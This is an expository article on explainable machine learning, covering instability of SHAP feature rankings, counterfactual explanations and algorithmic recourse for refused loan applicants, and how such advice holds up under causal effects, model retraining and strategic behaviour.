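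Other models divide the credit differently. A lasso usually keeps only one twin, which makes the ratio infinite. A random forest trains its trees independently, so the ratio approaches 1 as the forest grows. The twins can still swap ranks in a random forest, but their values are nearly equal, so the swap hardly matters.

Caraker and colleagues checked the core theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The theorem assumes only that equally good models rank two features in opposite orders. Whether they do so for a particular dataset has to be tested empirically. The boosting ratio also depends on the assumptions about splits and importance, which the Lean proof takes as given.

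### Averaging over retrained models

The remedy they propose, called DASH, gives up the total ranking. You train about 25 models with different seeds, compute each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in every model, and average the results. Then you test each pair of features with

Z = |average difference| / (s/√M)

where s is the standard deviation of the difference across the M models. If Z is below 1.96, you report a tie. Some training procedures produce the same model for every seed, in which case you can vary the training rows instead.

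Suppose savings has an average importance of 0.14 and debt 0.12, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.08 across 25 models. Z is then 0.02/(0.08/5) = 1.25, so the bank should report a tie. It can still report the combined importance of the two, which is usually steadier than either value alone.

A Z above 1.96 means that the order of the averages is probably right. Caraker and colleagues also take it as a sign that single models rank the pair reliably, but this is inconsistent with their own formula. With 25 models and Z = 2, the gap is only 0.4 standard deviations, so about 34% of single models would reverse the order.

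The number of models needed, M, depends on the pair. To keep the flip rate of the averages below 5%, M must be at least 2.71σ²/Δ², where Δ is the gap and σ is the standard deviation, so 25 models are enough when the gap is at least a third of a standard deviation. In simulations, averaging 25 models reduced flips to below 1% in one experiment and to 3–4% in another. For the worst pair in the breast cancer data, the rate with 25 models was still 29.8%. It fell to zero with 50, but only 50 models had been trained, so every average probably used the same ones. According to the formula, this pair would need about 120.

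Another option is to train the model so that its explanations change less when it is retrained on new data, as in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023).

### The average and the deployed model

An average over 25 models describes what the training procedure tends to learn from the data, but the applicant's decision came from one model. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about the set of near-optimal models, and that a single fixed model has a perfectly reproducible ranking. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues, by contrast, that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of that set.

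Which explanation is better depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know which measurements predict cancer should use the average across models, because a ranking from one model may not replicate. Someone debugging a deployed model, or auditing whether it relies on a stand-in for ethnicity, needs that model's own attributions. Caraker and colleagues' comparison of such audits to a coin flip applies to conclusions about the training procedure. Two auditors who examine the same deployed model, with the same exact method and settings, will get the same answer.

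They also suggest that refusal letters should name tied features jointly. This is hard to defend if the deployed model uses only one of them. Suppose the model relies on savings and ignores average bank balance, which is closely correlated with savings. Averaging would split the attribution between the two features, and the applicant might try to raise her balance in a way that has no effect on her score.

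The bank could avoid this conflict by deploying the average of the 25 models' scores. By the linearity axiom, the Shapley values of the averaged score are the averages of the individual models' signed Shapley values, provided the value function is the same. The steadier explanation would then also be faithful to the model that made the decision. This doesn't hold for DASH, because it averages absolute values. If savings gets +5 in one of two models and −5 in the other, its Shapley value for the averaged score is 0, but DASH would give 5. However, deploying the average would require running 25 models for each decision instead of one.

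## Finding a counterfactual

Instead of an attribution, the bank can give a refused applicant a counterfactual. Many inputs would usually get the other decision, so the bank searches for the closest one. If x is her file, t is the threshold and d measures distance, the problem is to

minimize d(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) ≥ t

If the model is a simple formula, you can find the closest counterfactual by hand. For most models you need an algorithm, and only some algorithms are guaranteed to find the closest one.

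### How the choice of distance picks the advice

Suppose a bank scores applicants with the formula 2 × income + savings − 10, with both amounts in units of €10,000, and approves anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and savings of €20,000 scores 6 + 2 − 10 = −2. Changing only one feature, she would need €10,000 more income or €20,000 more savings. But the closest approved point in ordinary straight-line distance is (3.8, 2.4), which is √(0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.89 away. Other distances give other advice:

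| Distance | Closest approved point | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | (3.8, 2.4) | €8,000 more income and €4,000 more savings |
| Sum of the changes | (4, 2) | €10,000 more income |
| Largest single change | (3.67, 2.67) | About €6,700 more of each |
| Sum, with savings counting a third as much | (3, 4) | €20,000 more savings |

Every row is true of the same model and the same applicant. Even the units affect which counterfactual is nearest. If the bank recorded savings in thousands of euros and left the units for income unchanged, the nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance would have about €9,975 more income and €50 more savings.

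Wachter and colleagues suggest a sum of changes in which each feature has its own scale:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance of people's values from the median value. Dividing each change by it removes the units. Minimizing the sum of these changes also tends to alter few features, because the total is smallest when only the feature that raises the score most per unit of distance changes. In the example, that feature is savings if the MAD of savings is more than twice that of income, and income if it is less than twice.

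They tested several distances on their network for predicting law students' grades, looking for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. With the unscaled squared distance, one student's earlier grade average had to go from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. The MAD-weighted sum changed only entrance exam scores and, for two students, race. The search had at first treated race as a continuous number and returned values such as 0.3, so the researchers ran it once with each permitted value and kept the closer result. For both Black students, that result changed their race to white.

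The median absolute deviation (MAD) is a sensible default scale, but it measures how much a feature varies between people, not how hard it is for one person to change it. For example, savings vary widely because some people are rich, but that doesn't make it easy to save €20,000. MAD is also zero for any feature where more than half of people have the same value, so those features need a different scale.

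### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

Many search algorithms can't handle the condition f(x′) ≥ t directly. Wachter and colleagues replace it with a penalty for missing a target score y′:

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In practice, you minimize over x′ with a fixed λ, increase λ, and repeat until the score is close enough to the target. In the example, with a target of 0 and the squared straight-line distance, λ = 1 gives a score of −0.33, λ = 10 gives −0.04 and λ = 100 gives −0.004. The score approaches the threshold without reaching it, so the applicant still falls just short of approval. To fix this, you can set the target slightly above the threshold and check that the final decision is an approval.

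### Further requirements

Getting the desired decision makes a counterfactual valid, but it can still be useless. In a review of 39 papers, Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, show how researchers add further requirements to the objective. You can usually write each one either as a constraint or as a penalty:

| Requirement | Constraint | Penalty |
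|---|---|---|
| Validity | f(x′) ≥ t | λ (f(x′) − y′)² |
| Few changes | At most k features differ | A cost for each changed feature |
| Plausibility | Outlier score of x′ below a limit | Distance from x′ to the training data |
| Feasibility | x′ ∈ A(x), the files she could come to have | Higher costs for harder changes |
| Diversity, for a set of counterfactuals | Every pair at least r apart | −ν det K, explained below |

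The set A(x) keeps features such as country of birth fixed and lets others, such as having a doctorate, change in only one direction. Under such constraints, a feasible counterfactual may not exist. For example, if the applicant could add at most €4,000 to her income and €10,000 to her savings, her score would rise by at most 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, which is less than the 2 she needs. These constraints do not account for how changing one feature can change another.

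Plausibility matters because the smallest change that crosses the threshold can describe an applicant unlike any real one. In an example from *Simple Steps to Success* (Hamer, Perello and colleagues, 2023), that change is to lower an applicant's credit score and slightly raise her bank balance, which makes her less like the people the model approves. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) measured how common implausible results are with an isolation forest, a set of random trees that flags a case as an outlier if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. Without a plausibility constraint, 96% of the closest counterfactuals found for random forests passed this check on the Adult income data, but only 22% passed on breast cancer data and 18% on measurements of seeds. With the constraint, every result passed, but the median search time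 rose from 1–12 seconds, depending on the dataset, to 9–43 seconds.

The best-known method for finding diverse counterfactuals is DiCE (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020), which searches for several at once. According to the 2021 survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, this lets users choose the ones they find easier to understand. DiCE rewards the determinant of a matrix K whose entry for counterfactuals i and j is 1/(1 + their distance). For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 minus the square of that entry. If distance is the plain sum of changes, (4, 2) and (3, 4) are 3 apart and get 1 − (1/4)² = 0.94, while (4, 2) and (3.9, 2.2) are only 0.3 apart and get 0.41. The reward is therefore larger for the first pair, which gives the applicant a real choice between income and savings.

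### Gradient and evolutionary search

Wachter and colleagues minimize their objective with the same optimizer they use to train the network. The search starts from a random x′ and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. It can get stuck at a local minimum, a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so they start from several random points and keep the best result. They suggest offering the other minima as alternative counterfactuals.

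Gradient-based search works for any model with useful gradients, which excludes decision trees. For trees and for categorical features, people commonly use evolutionary algorithms, which alter candidates at random and keep the best. Neither method is guaranteed to find a counterfactual when one exists, and there may be a much closer one than the one it finds.

Khouna and colleagues report that heuristic methods for tree ensembles have recommended changes more than ten times as large as necessary. They add that the size of the error can vary between applicants, so one is told to make a nearly minimal change and another a much larger change than she needs. An applicant who receives only the advice can't tell whether a much smaller change would have been enough.

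### An optimum or a proof that none exists

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) turns the search into an integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each feature a person can change, you list the permitted changes and assign each a number for its difficulty. A yes-or-no variable records whether each change is picked, and the solver can pick at most one per feature. The solver then finds the combination with the lowest total difficulty that raises the score to the threshold, or proves that no permitted combination does. In the paper's experiments on credit data, this took less than 0.1 seconds.

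The program considers only the changes on its list, so it can miss a closer counterfactual. If the two-feature applicant can change income and savings only in steps of €5,000, the closest approved point in straight-line distance is (4, 2), at distance 1, because no listed change reaches (3.8, 2.4). Steps of €1,000 would reach it. The costs can take almost any form, since the program looks them up in a table. Ustun and colleagues base them on percentiles, so that moving past many other people costs more than moving past a few.

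Their software can also produce a list of options, which they call a flipset. In their hypothetical example, a person could cut her credit cards from five to three, reduce her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

An auditor can use proofs that no option exists to count, before deployment, how many people a model would leave without recourse. Ustun and colleagues show that a linear model offers recourse to everyone if people can change all of its features and it doesn't give everyone the same decision. A single unchangeable feature can be enough to remove that guarantee. For example, if a model approves only people with a "yes" on every feature, someone with a permanent "no" on one of them can never get approved. A proof that someone has no recourse also depends on the limits set for the features that person can change, so the researchers recommend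 loose limits. The solver may then recommend raising an income from $50,000 to $1 million, but such a large change is easy to spot.

*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) extended integer programming to random forests and boosted trees. A tree ensemble compares each feature with a limited number of thresholds. If its trees split savings only at €2,000 and €6,000, every amount between the two leads to the same leaves, so the solver only has to choose an interval for each feature. Ten features with 20 thresholds each still give about 17 trillion combinations, but the solver can rule out huge groups of them at once.

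Khouna and colleagues solve the same problem with constraint programming. Each feature has a variable for the interval its value falls in, and each leaf has a variable for whether the counterfactual reaches it. The counterfactual must reach exactly one leaf per tree, that leaf must agree with the chosen intervals, and the values of the reached leaves must add up to a score that gives the desired decision. The solver repeatedly removes values that have become impossible. On ensembles of 100 trees of depth up to 5, both this method and Parmentier and Vidal's proved the optimum in more than 99% of searches, with a limit of 15 minutes per search. Constraint programming was usually faster. If you stop either solver early, you get the best counterfactual found so far and a lower bound on the distance to the nearest one, which together limit how much farther away than necessary your counterfactual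 can be.

At the exact optimum, (3.8, 2.4), the applicant's score is zero, so a slight change to the model when the bank retrains it could get her refused again.

### Paths through real cases

The algorithm in *FACE* (2019) searches for a path through the training data. It connects each case to similar cases and gives each connection a weight that rises with its length and falls with the density of the data around it. You can also exclude connections that represent changes a person couldn't make. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, then finds the path with the lowest total weight to a case in a dense enough region for which the model predicts the desired outcome with enough confidence.

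Suppose past applicants include two at (3.5, 2.2) and (4, 2.5). The path could lead through the first, where the score is −0.8, to the second, where it is 0.5. The endpoint is 1.12 from the applicant, farther than the optimum at 0.89, but it matches a real past applicant. FACE is guaranteed to find the path with the lowest total weight in its graph if one exists, but the graph may omit a closer counterfactual or contain no path at all.

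The graph can also become very large. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) describes an implementation whose memory use grows with the square of the number of cases, so it uses only a sample of the data. The 45,222 people in the Adult data would require a table of about 2 billion entries. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) instead estimates density with a Bayesian network, a model of how the features depend on one another, and penalizes each segment of a path for its length and improbability.

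StEP, a method by Hamer and colleagues, gives the applicant directions to move in rather than a target point. It groups the training data into clusters and, for each cluster, adds up the arrows from the applicant to the cluster's approved cases, weighted by distance. She moves some way in one of these directions and asks for new ones if she is still refused. For example, if she is at (3, 2), a cluster contains approved people at (4, 3) and (4, 4), and the weight is 1 divided by the squared distance, the direction is ½(1, 1) + ⅕(1, 2) = (0.7, 0.9).

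They prove that only directions of this form satisfy six axioms. One axiom requires that refused cases have no influence, and another requires the same of the model's outputs for inputs outside the data. They also say that the axioms make the choice of units irrelevant. This seems wrong, because changing the units of one feature changes the distances and therefore the weights. In the example, measuring savings in thousands of euros would change the advice from about €12,900 of savings per €10,000 of income to about €12,000.

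### Images

For a photograph, the closest image with a different label often looks identical to the original, because imperceptible changes to many pixels can be enough to change a network's output. Such a counterfactual is valid but shows a person nothing. Researchers therefore often search through a generative model G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic image:

minimize λ (f(G(z)) − y′)² + d(x, G(z)) over z

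If G produces only realistic images, the search is less likely to end in invisible noise. Verma and colleagues describe generators that learn to output counterfactuals directly, so each input doesn't need a new search. Generative methods don't guarantee the closest counterfactual, and their results also depend on what G learned. If every wolf in G's training data stood in snow, turning a husky into a wolf might add snow even if snow doesn't affect the classifier's output. Finding counterfactuals for text is also difficult because most small changes to a sentence produce nonsense.

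### Which searches are hard

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, collected results on how quickly the search gets harder as models grow. Finding the closest counterfactual takes polynomial time for linear models, single decision trees and monotonic models, whose score never falls when a feature rises. It is NP-hard for ReLU networks and tree ensembles, and for nearest-neighbour classifiers with yes-or-no features. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. Requiring plausibility makes the search NP-hard even for linear models if a neural network determines plausibility.

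The result for linear models assumes simple costs. If every change has the same cost, you can make the changes that raise the score most, largest first, until it reaches the threshold. If costs differ, the problem is NP-hard because it includes the knapsack problem as a special case, although solvers handled Ustun and colleagues' examples easily.

For ReLU networks, the smallest change is also hard to approximate, which is not true of all NP-hard problems. Artelt and colleagues cite an earlier result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of about ln n of the smallest change, where n is the number of neurons. For 1,000 neurons, that factor is about 7.

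Artelt and colleagues' own theorems cover the penalty form of the objective with binary features. If P ≠ NP, then for every polynomial p, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an objective value within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, averages of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models.

The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula, where each clause offers three alternatives. From any such formula, you can build a network that outputs 0 if the input satisfies every clause and at least M if it doesn't. You then ask for a counterfactual with a target of 0. If the formula has a solution, the best value of the objective is at most the penalty for changing the inputs. If M is also large enough, any output other than 0 gives a value more than 2^p(n) times the best one,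 so an algorithm with the stated guarantee would have to find a solution to the formula.

The difficulty in this proof is finding any valid counterfactual. A bank normally knows some already, because it has approved people before. If there are d yes-or-no features and distance is the number of changes, an approved person differs from the applicant in at most d features, and the closest counterfactual differs in at least one. The approved person is thus at most d times as far away as the closest counterfactual, so the theorem doesn't imply that a bank's advice must involve exponentially more changes than necessary. The theorem also concerns the worst case, which is why exact solvers can still succeed on ordinary tree ensembles. For continuous features, most of these questions remain open.

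None of these theorems relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger assumption that 3-SAT requires exponential time. They need only P ≠ NP.

A semifactual describes a change that would have made no difference: "Even if you had saved €10,000 more, we would have refused you." One version of the problem is to find the largest change that leaves the decision the same. This takes polynomial time for linear models and is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Another is to find the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. This is probably harder for ReLU networks, since even checking a proposed set is hard. Artelt and colleagues found no results on approximating semifactuals.

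### Nine axioms and five types of counterfactual

All of these methods look for new values that would change one person's decision. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, ask what else a counterfactual could be. They consider models whose features have finitely many values, and nine axioms for a method that explains their decisions:

- **Success:** every case gets at least one explanation.
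- **Non-triviality:** no explanation is empty.
- **Equivalence:** cases with the same decision get the same explanations.
- **Feasibility:** an explanation lists only values the case already has. This is unrelated to whether a person can make a change.
- **Coreness:** it lists only values shared by every case with that decision.
- **Sceptical validity:** replacing all the listed values, with any others, changes the decision.
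- **Novelty:** it lists only values the case doesn't have.
- **Strong validity:** every case with the listed values gets a different decision.
- **Weak validity:** putting the listed values into this case changes its decision.

They prove that seven combinations are impossible:

1. Success, non-triviality, coreness
2. Success, feasibility, sceptical validity
3. Success, novelty, strong validity
4. Success, non-triviality, feasibility, novelty
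5. Success, feasibility, weak validity
6. Success, non-triviality, equivalence, feasibility
7. Success, non-triviality, equivalence, novelty

Success appears in all seven, because a method that never returns anything trivially satisfies the other eight axioms. A model that approves people with exactly one of two accounts shows how success, novelty and strong validity conflict. Someone with neither account can get approved by opening the first, but only if she doesn't also open the second, so no new value guarantees approval regardless of the rest of her file.

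The axioms lead to five types of counterfactual. To see them in the loan example, suppose income can only be €30,000, €40,000 or €50,000, and savings only €0, €20,000 or €40,000. The applicant still has an income of €30,000 and savings of €20,000.

| Type | What it lists | Examples for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Values that every refused person has | None |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Her own values, where replacing them with any others would get her approved | Income of €30,000 |
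| Global sufficient reason | Values that get anyone approved | Income of €40,000 with savings of €20,000 |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | Values she lacks that get anyone approved | Income of €50,000; savings of €40,000 |
| Credulous sufficient reason | Values she lacks that get her approved if the rest of her file stays the same | Income of €40,000 |

Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods, including Wachter and colleagues', produce credulous sufficient reasons. These always exist but give the weakest guarantee. For example, an income of €40,000 would get the applicant the loan unless she had spent her savings in the meantime, while €50,000 would get it whatever her savings were. Giving a range for each feature, such as an income of at least €40,000 with savings of at least €20,000, also makes advice more robust. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart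 and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on users.

Amgoud and Cooper consider necessary reasons better suited to people because such reasons are shorter. This seems doubtful when the explanation is used as advice. An applicant who is told "You would have got the loan if your income hadn't been €30,000" doesn't learn how much income she needs, and the statement is no longer true once €20,000 is also a possible income.

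Checking that a counterfactual works is much easier than checking that it is the smallest. For a model written as a logical formula, checking that it works takes one evaluation, while checking that it is the smallest is co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. A loan applicant with access to the model could easily confirm that a change would get her the loan, but a bank that calls it the smallest possible change should be able to show a solver's proof that no smaller change would work.

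## Whether the advice will work when acted on

A solver's proof that a change is the smallest possible assumes that the model and the applicant's other features stay the same. An applicant who follows the advice may change other features too. By the time she reapplies, the bank may have retrained its model, and other people may have followed the same advice. *Counterfactuals Without Worlds* argues that many counterfactual explanations are under-specified rather than false. To serve as advice, a counterfactual should also state which actions it allows, how the features affect one another, and whether the decision rule will stay the same.

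### When one feature changes another

The applicant from the previous example has an income of €30,000 and savings of €20,000. In units of €10,000, her score is 2 × income + savings − 10 = −2, and she needs 0. The bank could advise her to earn €10,000 more. But suppose people in her position save 30% of any extra income. A causal graph of the features then has an arrow from income to savings, so a raise increases her score both directly and through her savings.

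Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, search for the cheapest action instead of the closest approved file. They predict the effect of an action with a structural causal model, which has an equation for each feature in terms of its causes and a personal term u for everything else. Here the equation is savings = 0.3 × income + u, and the prediction takes three steps:

1. Work out u from her current file: 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.1.
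2. Set income to its new value.
3. Recompute savings with the same u.

With an income of €38,700, her savings come to about €22,600 and her score to 0. She therefore needs only €8,700 more income.

Side effects can also work against her. If the better-paid job is in an expensive city and costs her €3,000 of savings, earning €10,000 more leaves her score at −0.3, and the bank refuses her again. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing just the features a counterfactual lists is guaranteed to produce the counterfactual file only if those features don't affect any others.

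Whether the advice works also depends on the kind of action. A hard intervention fixes a feature and cuts it off from its causes. A greenhouse, for example, fixes a crop's temperature at any altitude. An additive intervention changes a feature but lets its causes continue to affect it. Someone who borrows from family to raise her bank balance, for example, can still add to it by saving part of her income. Other features, such as a credit score, can change only through their causes, so people should never be advised to change them directly.

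Karimi and colleagues compared counterfactual and causal advice for 50 people in German credit data whom a model had classed as risky. Actions taken straight from counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than causal ones for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. One 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years under the counterfactual advice, while the causal advice was to apply a year later for $800 less. The causal method could not have done worse in this comparison, because it searches a wider range of actions and does not count their side effects as effort. The percentages also depend on a causal graph that the researchers assumed and on equations that they fitted to the data.

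### Improving the applicant or fooling the model

Causal recourse still aims to change the model's decision, which can change without any change in the outcome the model predicts. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor can get in by taking cough drops, which hide a symptom without curing the infection. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls this gaming and uses "improvement" for actions that change the outcome itself. Getting vaccinated would be an improvement because it lowers the risk of infection.

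Improvement-focused recourse recommends the action that takes the least effort while giving the person a probability of at least γ of the good outcome. It recommends changing only causes of the outcome, since any other change would take effort without raising that probability.

The person also needs the model to accept her. Suppose the model accepts scores above t, and its average score after the action equals γ. Let η be the probability that it accepts her. Her score is at most 1 if it accepts her and at most t if it doesn't, so γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, which rearranges to

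η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, she has at least a 90% chance of acceptance. The assumption about the average score holds for an optimal model if γ describes a group of similar people and no hidden variable causes two of the variables in the graph. If γ describes her alone, the guarantee requires a new predictor that also uses her old file and the action she took.

In simulations where people could easily game the model, counterfactuals and causal recourse almost never improved the outcome. When the task was to predict programming skill, both methods recommended that everyone polish their profile on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for example by adding more commits (recorded changes to code). Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or work experience. This took more effort, but other models trained on the same data nearly always accepted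 people who did it, and were unlikely to accept those who had polished their profiles. These experiments assumed correct causal knowledge, which a bank rarely has.

König and colleagues grant that gaming a model may be justified if its task is morally questionable. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, object more broadly that advice assumes the model is fair and makes the refusal the applicant's problem to fix. In their example, a bank refuses a 65-year-old mainly because of age. It could say that someone five to ten years younger would have got the loan, or that $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income would have been enough for approval. Only the second statement is usable as advice, but it hides the main reason. A bank could avoid this by giving both statements.

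### When the causal graph is uncertain

We often can't tell from data alone which way the arrows in a causal graph point. If income and savings rise together, people may be saving out of their income, or they may be using savings to pay for training that leads to better jobs. In the second case, €8,700 more income wouldn't add to the applicant's savings, and her score would be −0.26. Raising her income by €10,000 would work in either case.

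*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches for such actions automatically. It starts from a set of graphs that all imply the same conditional independences in the data. For each graph, it fits the equations with Gaussian processes, which give a range of plausible curves instead of a single one. It then uses gradient descent to find actions that take little effort, and checks each action on fresh samples from every graph. One version requires the action to work under all the graphs, and a relaxed version requires it to work under a chosen share of them.

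The relaxed version finds advice for more people, but the advice can be much worse. In a simulation with 20 features and 20 possible graphs, the strict version found an action for 341 of 1,000 people, and it worked for 251 of them. Requiring success under only 80% of the graphs produced actions for 436 people, but only 184 of those actions worked. The 80% rule lets an action fail under four graphs, and the true graph can be among them. All 436 actions had passed the method's own check on fresh samples, so passing that check was no evidence that an action would work.

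Relaxing the requirement worked better on partly simulated loan data. When applicants couldn't raise their savings directly, only 19 of 1,000 had an action that worked under all eight graphs. When an action had to work under only half of the graphs, 202 applicants had one, and more people succeeded in total. Both versions require fitting and checking every graph, and the number of graphs can grow exponentially with the number of undecided arrows.

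### When the bank retrains its model

The applicant's closest approved point was an income of €38,000 with savings of €24,000. If retraining lowers the weight on income from 2 to 1.8, the same income and savings score 1.8 × 3.8 + 2.4 − 10 = −0.76, and the bank refuses her.

Robust recourse looks for advice that works for a whole set of models. If each weight can shift by up to 0.2, the worst case for her is 1.8 for income and 0.8 for savings. The closest point that the bank would still approve is about (4.39, 2.62), at a distance of 1.52 instead of 0.89, so she has to change her file 70% more. Other sets of possible changes require less:

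| Changes the advice has to survive | Closest safe point | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3.80, 2.40) | 0.89 |
| Up to 0.2 moves from one weight to the other | (3.85, 2.56) | 1.02 |
| The weights change by up to 0.2 in total | (4.10, 2.61) | 1.26 |
| Each weight changes by up to 0.2 | (4.39, 2.62) | 1.52 |

Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, give an algorithm for choosing advice when the model's weights can change by at most α in total. It minimizes the sum of a penalty for a low score and λ times the effort, under the worst model within that bound. The worst change puts all of α on the weight whose feature has the largest absolute value. With d features there are only 2d such changes, because each weight can go up or down. The algorithm solves a convex problem for each change and keeps the solution with the lowest sum.

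This is provably optimal for linear and logistic models. The paper states the theorem for other measures of change as well, but the proof seems to work only for the total change. If the bound is on the straight-line distance between the old and new weights, the worst change usually spreads over several weights. For neural networks, the algorithm uses a linear approximation near the applicant and has no guarantee.

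On German credit data with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the optimal price averaged 0.85, compared with 1.03 for ROAR, an earlier gradient-based method, under the same bound. On small business loans the averages were 0.32 and 1.25, though ROAR's results varied so much that its average is only a rough estimate. Allowing every weight to change by 0.5 raised the optimal prices to 1.12 and 0.53, as expected, since that bound permits many more models. A low price doesn't guarantee approval, because the price trades off a shortfall in the score against effort. Kyaw and colleagues also measured approval separately and found that, for linear models, their algorithm reached high approval rates that earlier methods either did not reach or reached only with much more effort.

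A bound on the weights can include models that predict badly, which the bank would never deploy. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, cover only near-optimal models. They approximate the set of these models by an ellipsoid around the best weights θ̂. Its shape comes from the matrix H of second derivatives of the training loss, and its size from the extra loss ε that they tolerate. The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to a file x is

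θ̂ᵀx − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x)

Finding the closest file whose lowest score reaches the threshold is then a convex problem. The square root is large for files unlike those in the training data, so the method steers people towards files that resemble the training data.

The second row of the table shows why such a set can require less effort. Among past applicants, income and savings may rise together so closely that the data determine the sum of the two weights but not how it is split. The near-optimal models then form a very thin ellipse, and an applicant who raises both features is fairly safe under all of them. The two weights change by 0.4 in total in this row, twice as much as in the row below, but the advice requires less effort.

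In experiments on several datasets, ElliCE's counterfactuals were more robust than those of competing methods and about as close to the original files, and the method ran 10 to 1,000 times faster. Its guarantee holds for models in the ellipsoid, which only approximates the real set of near-optimal models. For neural networks, the guarantee covers only changes to the last layer, although retraining normally changes every layer.

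*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) introduces BetaRCE, a method that makes no assumption about weights. The bank specifies how it might retrain its model, for example with new random seeds, other settings or slightly different data. BetaRCE trains a sample of such models and counts how many approve the counterfactual. A standard Bayesian calculation turns the count into a lower bound on the share of all such models that would approve it. If 18 out of 18 approve, you can be 95% confident that the share is at least 90%. This is fewer than the 29 draws in the soft stability test because the calculation starts from a prior that favours shares near 0 or 1.

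BetaRCE starts from a counterfactual that any other method has found and moves it until the bound reaches the level the user wants. A higher level usually requires moving it farther. In the experiments, the bounds held, and the results stayed closer to the starting counterfactuals than those of rival methods. However, the search can reuse the same sample of models for every candidate. If it tries many candidates this way, the bound for the first one that passes may be too optimistic.

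Similarly accurate models often disagree about individual people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, takes a list of such models, which can include regressions, networks and decision trees together, and a budget for the applicant's effort. The algorithm, ORPM, plays a repeated game. In each round, it finds the change within the budget that does best against a weighted mix of the models, then gives more weight to the models that still score the applicant low. After T rounds with n models, the distance from the game's equilibrium is at most

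2B√(ln n / T) + the average error of the searches

where B is the largest possible loss. With ten models, B = 1 and exact searches, getting within 0.1 takes about 920 rounds.

If every model's loss is convex, this guarantee holds for the average of the changes found along the way. Otherwise, it holds for picking one of those changes at random, which is little use to someone who has to follow a single piece of advice. For trees, a solver can still bound how far the best change found is from the optimum. Jabbari found that ORPM often matched or beat methods designed for one type of model. But requiring more diverse models to agree could greatly reduce the share of people approved within the budget.

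The choice between these methods depends mainly on what the bank expects to change. If it refits the same logistic regression on similar data, ElliCE covers the most relevant models. If it may switch from a regression to boosted trees, it needs BetaRCE or ORPM, with both kinds of model in the sample. None of them protects applicants against a change the bank did not account for, such as a stricter threshold in a recession.

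The bank could instead promise to honour its advice until a certain date, which requires no robust search. But König and colleagues point out that if the advice doesn't improve the outcome, this promise commits the bank to decisions it knows are wrong.

### When many people follow the same advice

Advice can also fail because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens software engineers partly by their GitHub activity. If the company advises rejected applicants to make more commits, many may use tools that generate commits automatically. Activity then no longer indicates skill, and a model retrained on the new applications will ignore it. Advice is performatively valid if, among the applicants who follow it, the best retrained model still accepts everyone the original model would have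 accepted.

They prove that, without hidden common causes, the advice can fail for only two reasons. One is that it changes an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity, which results from skill. The other is that the model or the advice uses such an effect to determine who should do what. A hypothetical example shows that this can make even good advice fail.

Suppose half of a company's applicants have a degree, and 55% of those are qualified. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub. Of those without one, 45% are qualified, and only those 45% are active. The company accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified, so it rejects only people with neither a degree nor any activity. If everyone it rejects got a degree, the training would qualify only 18% of them, because they are the weakest applicants.

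Now the company retrains its model on 800 ordinary applicants and 200 of these reapplicants. Of the 400 ordinary applicants with degrees, 220 are qualified, but only about 36 of the 200 reapplicants are. In total, about 256 of the 600 applicants with degrees are qualified, or 43%, so the new model refuses everyone with a degree, including people who never needed any advice.

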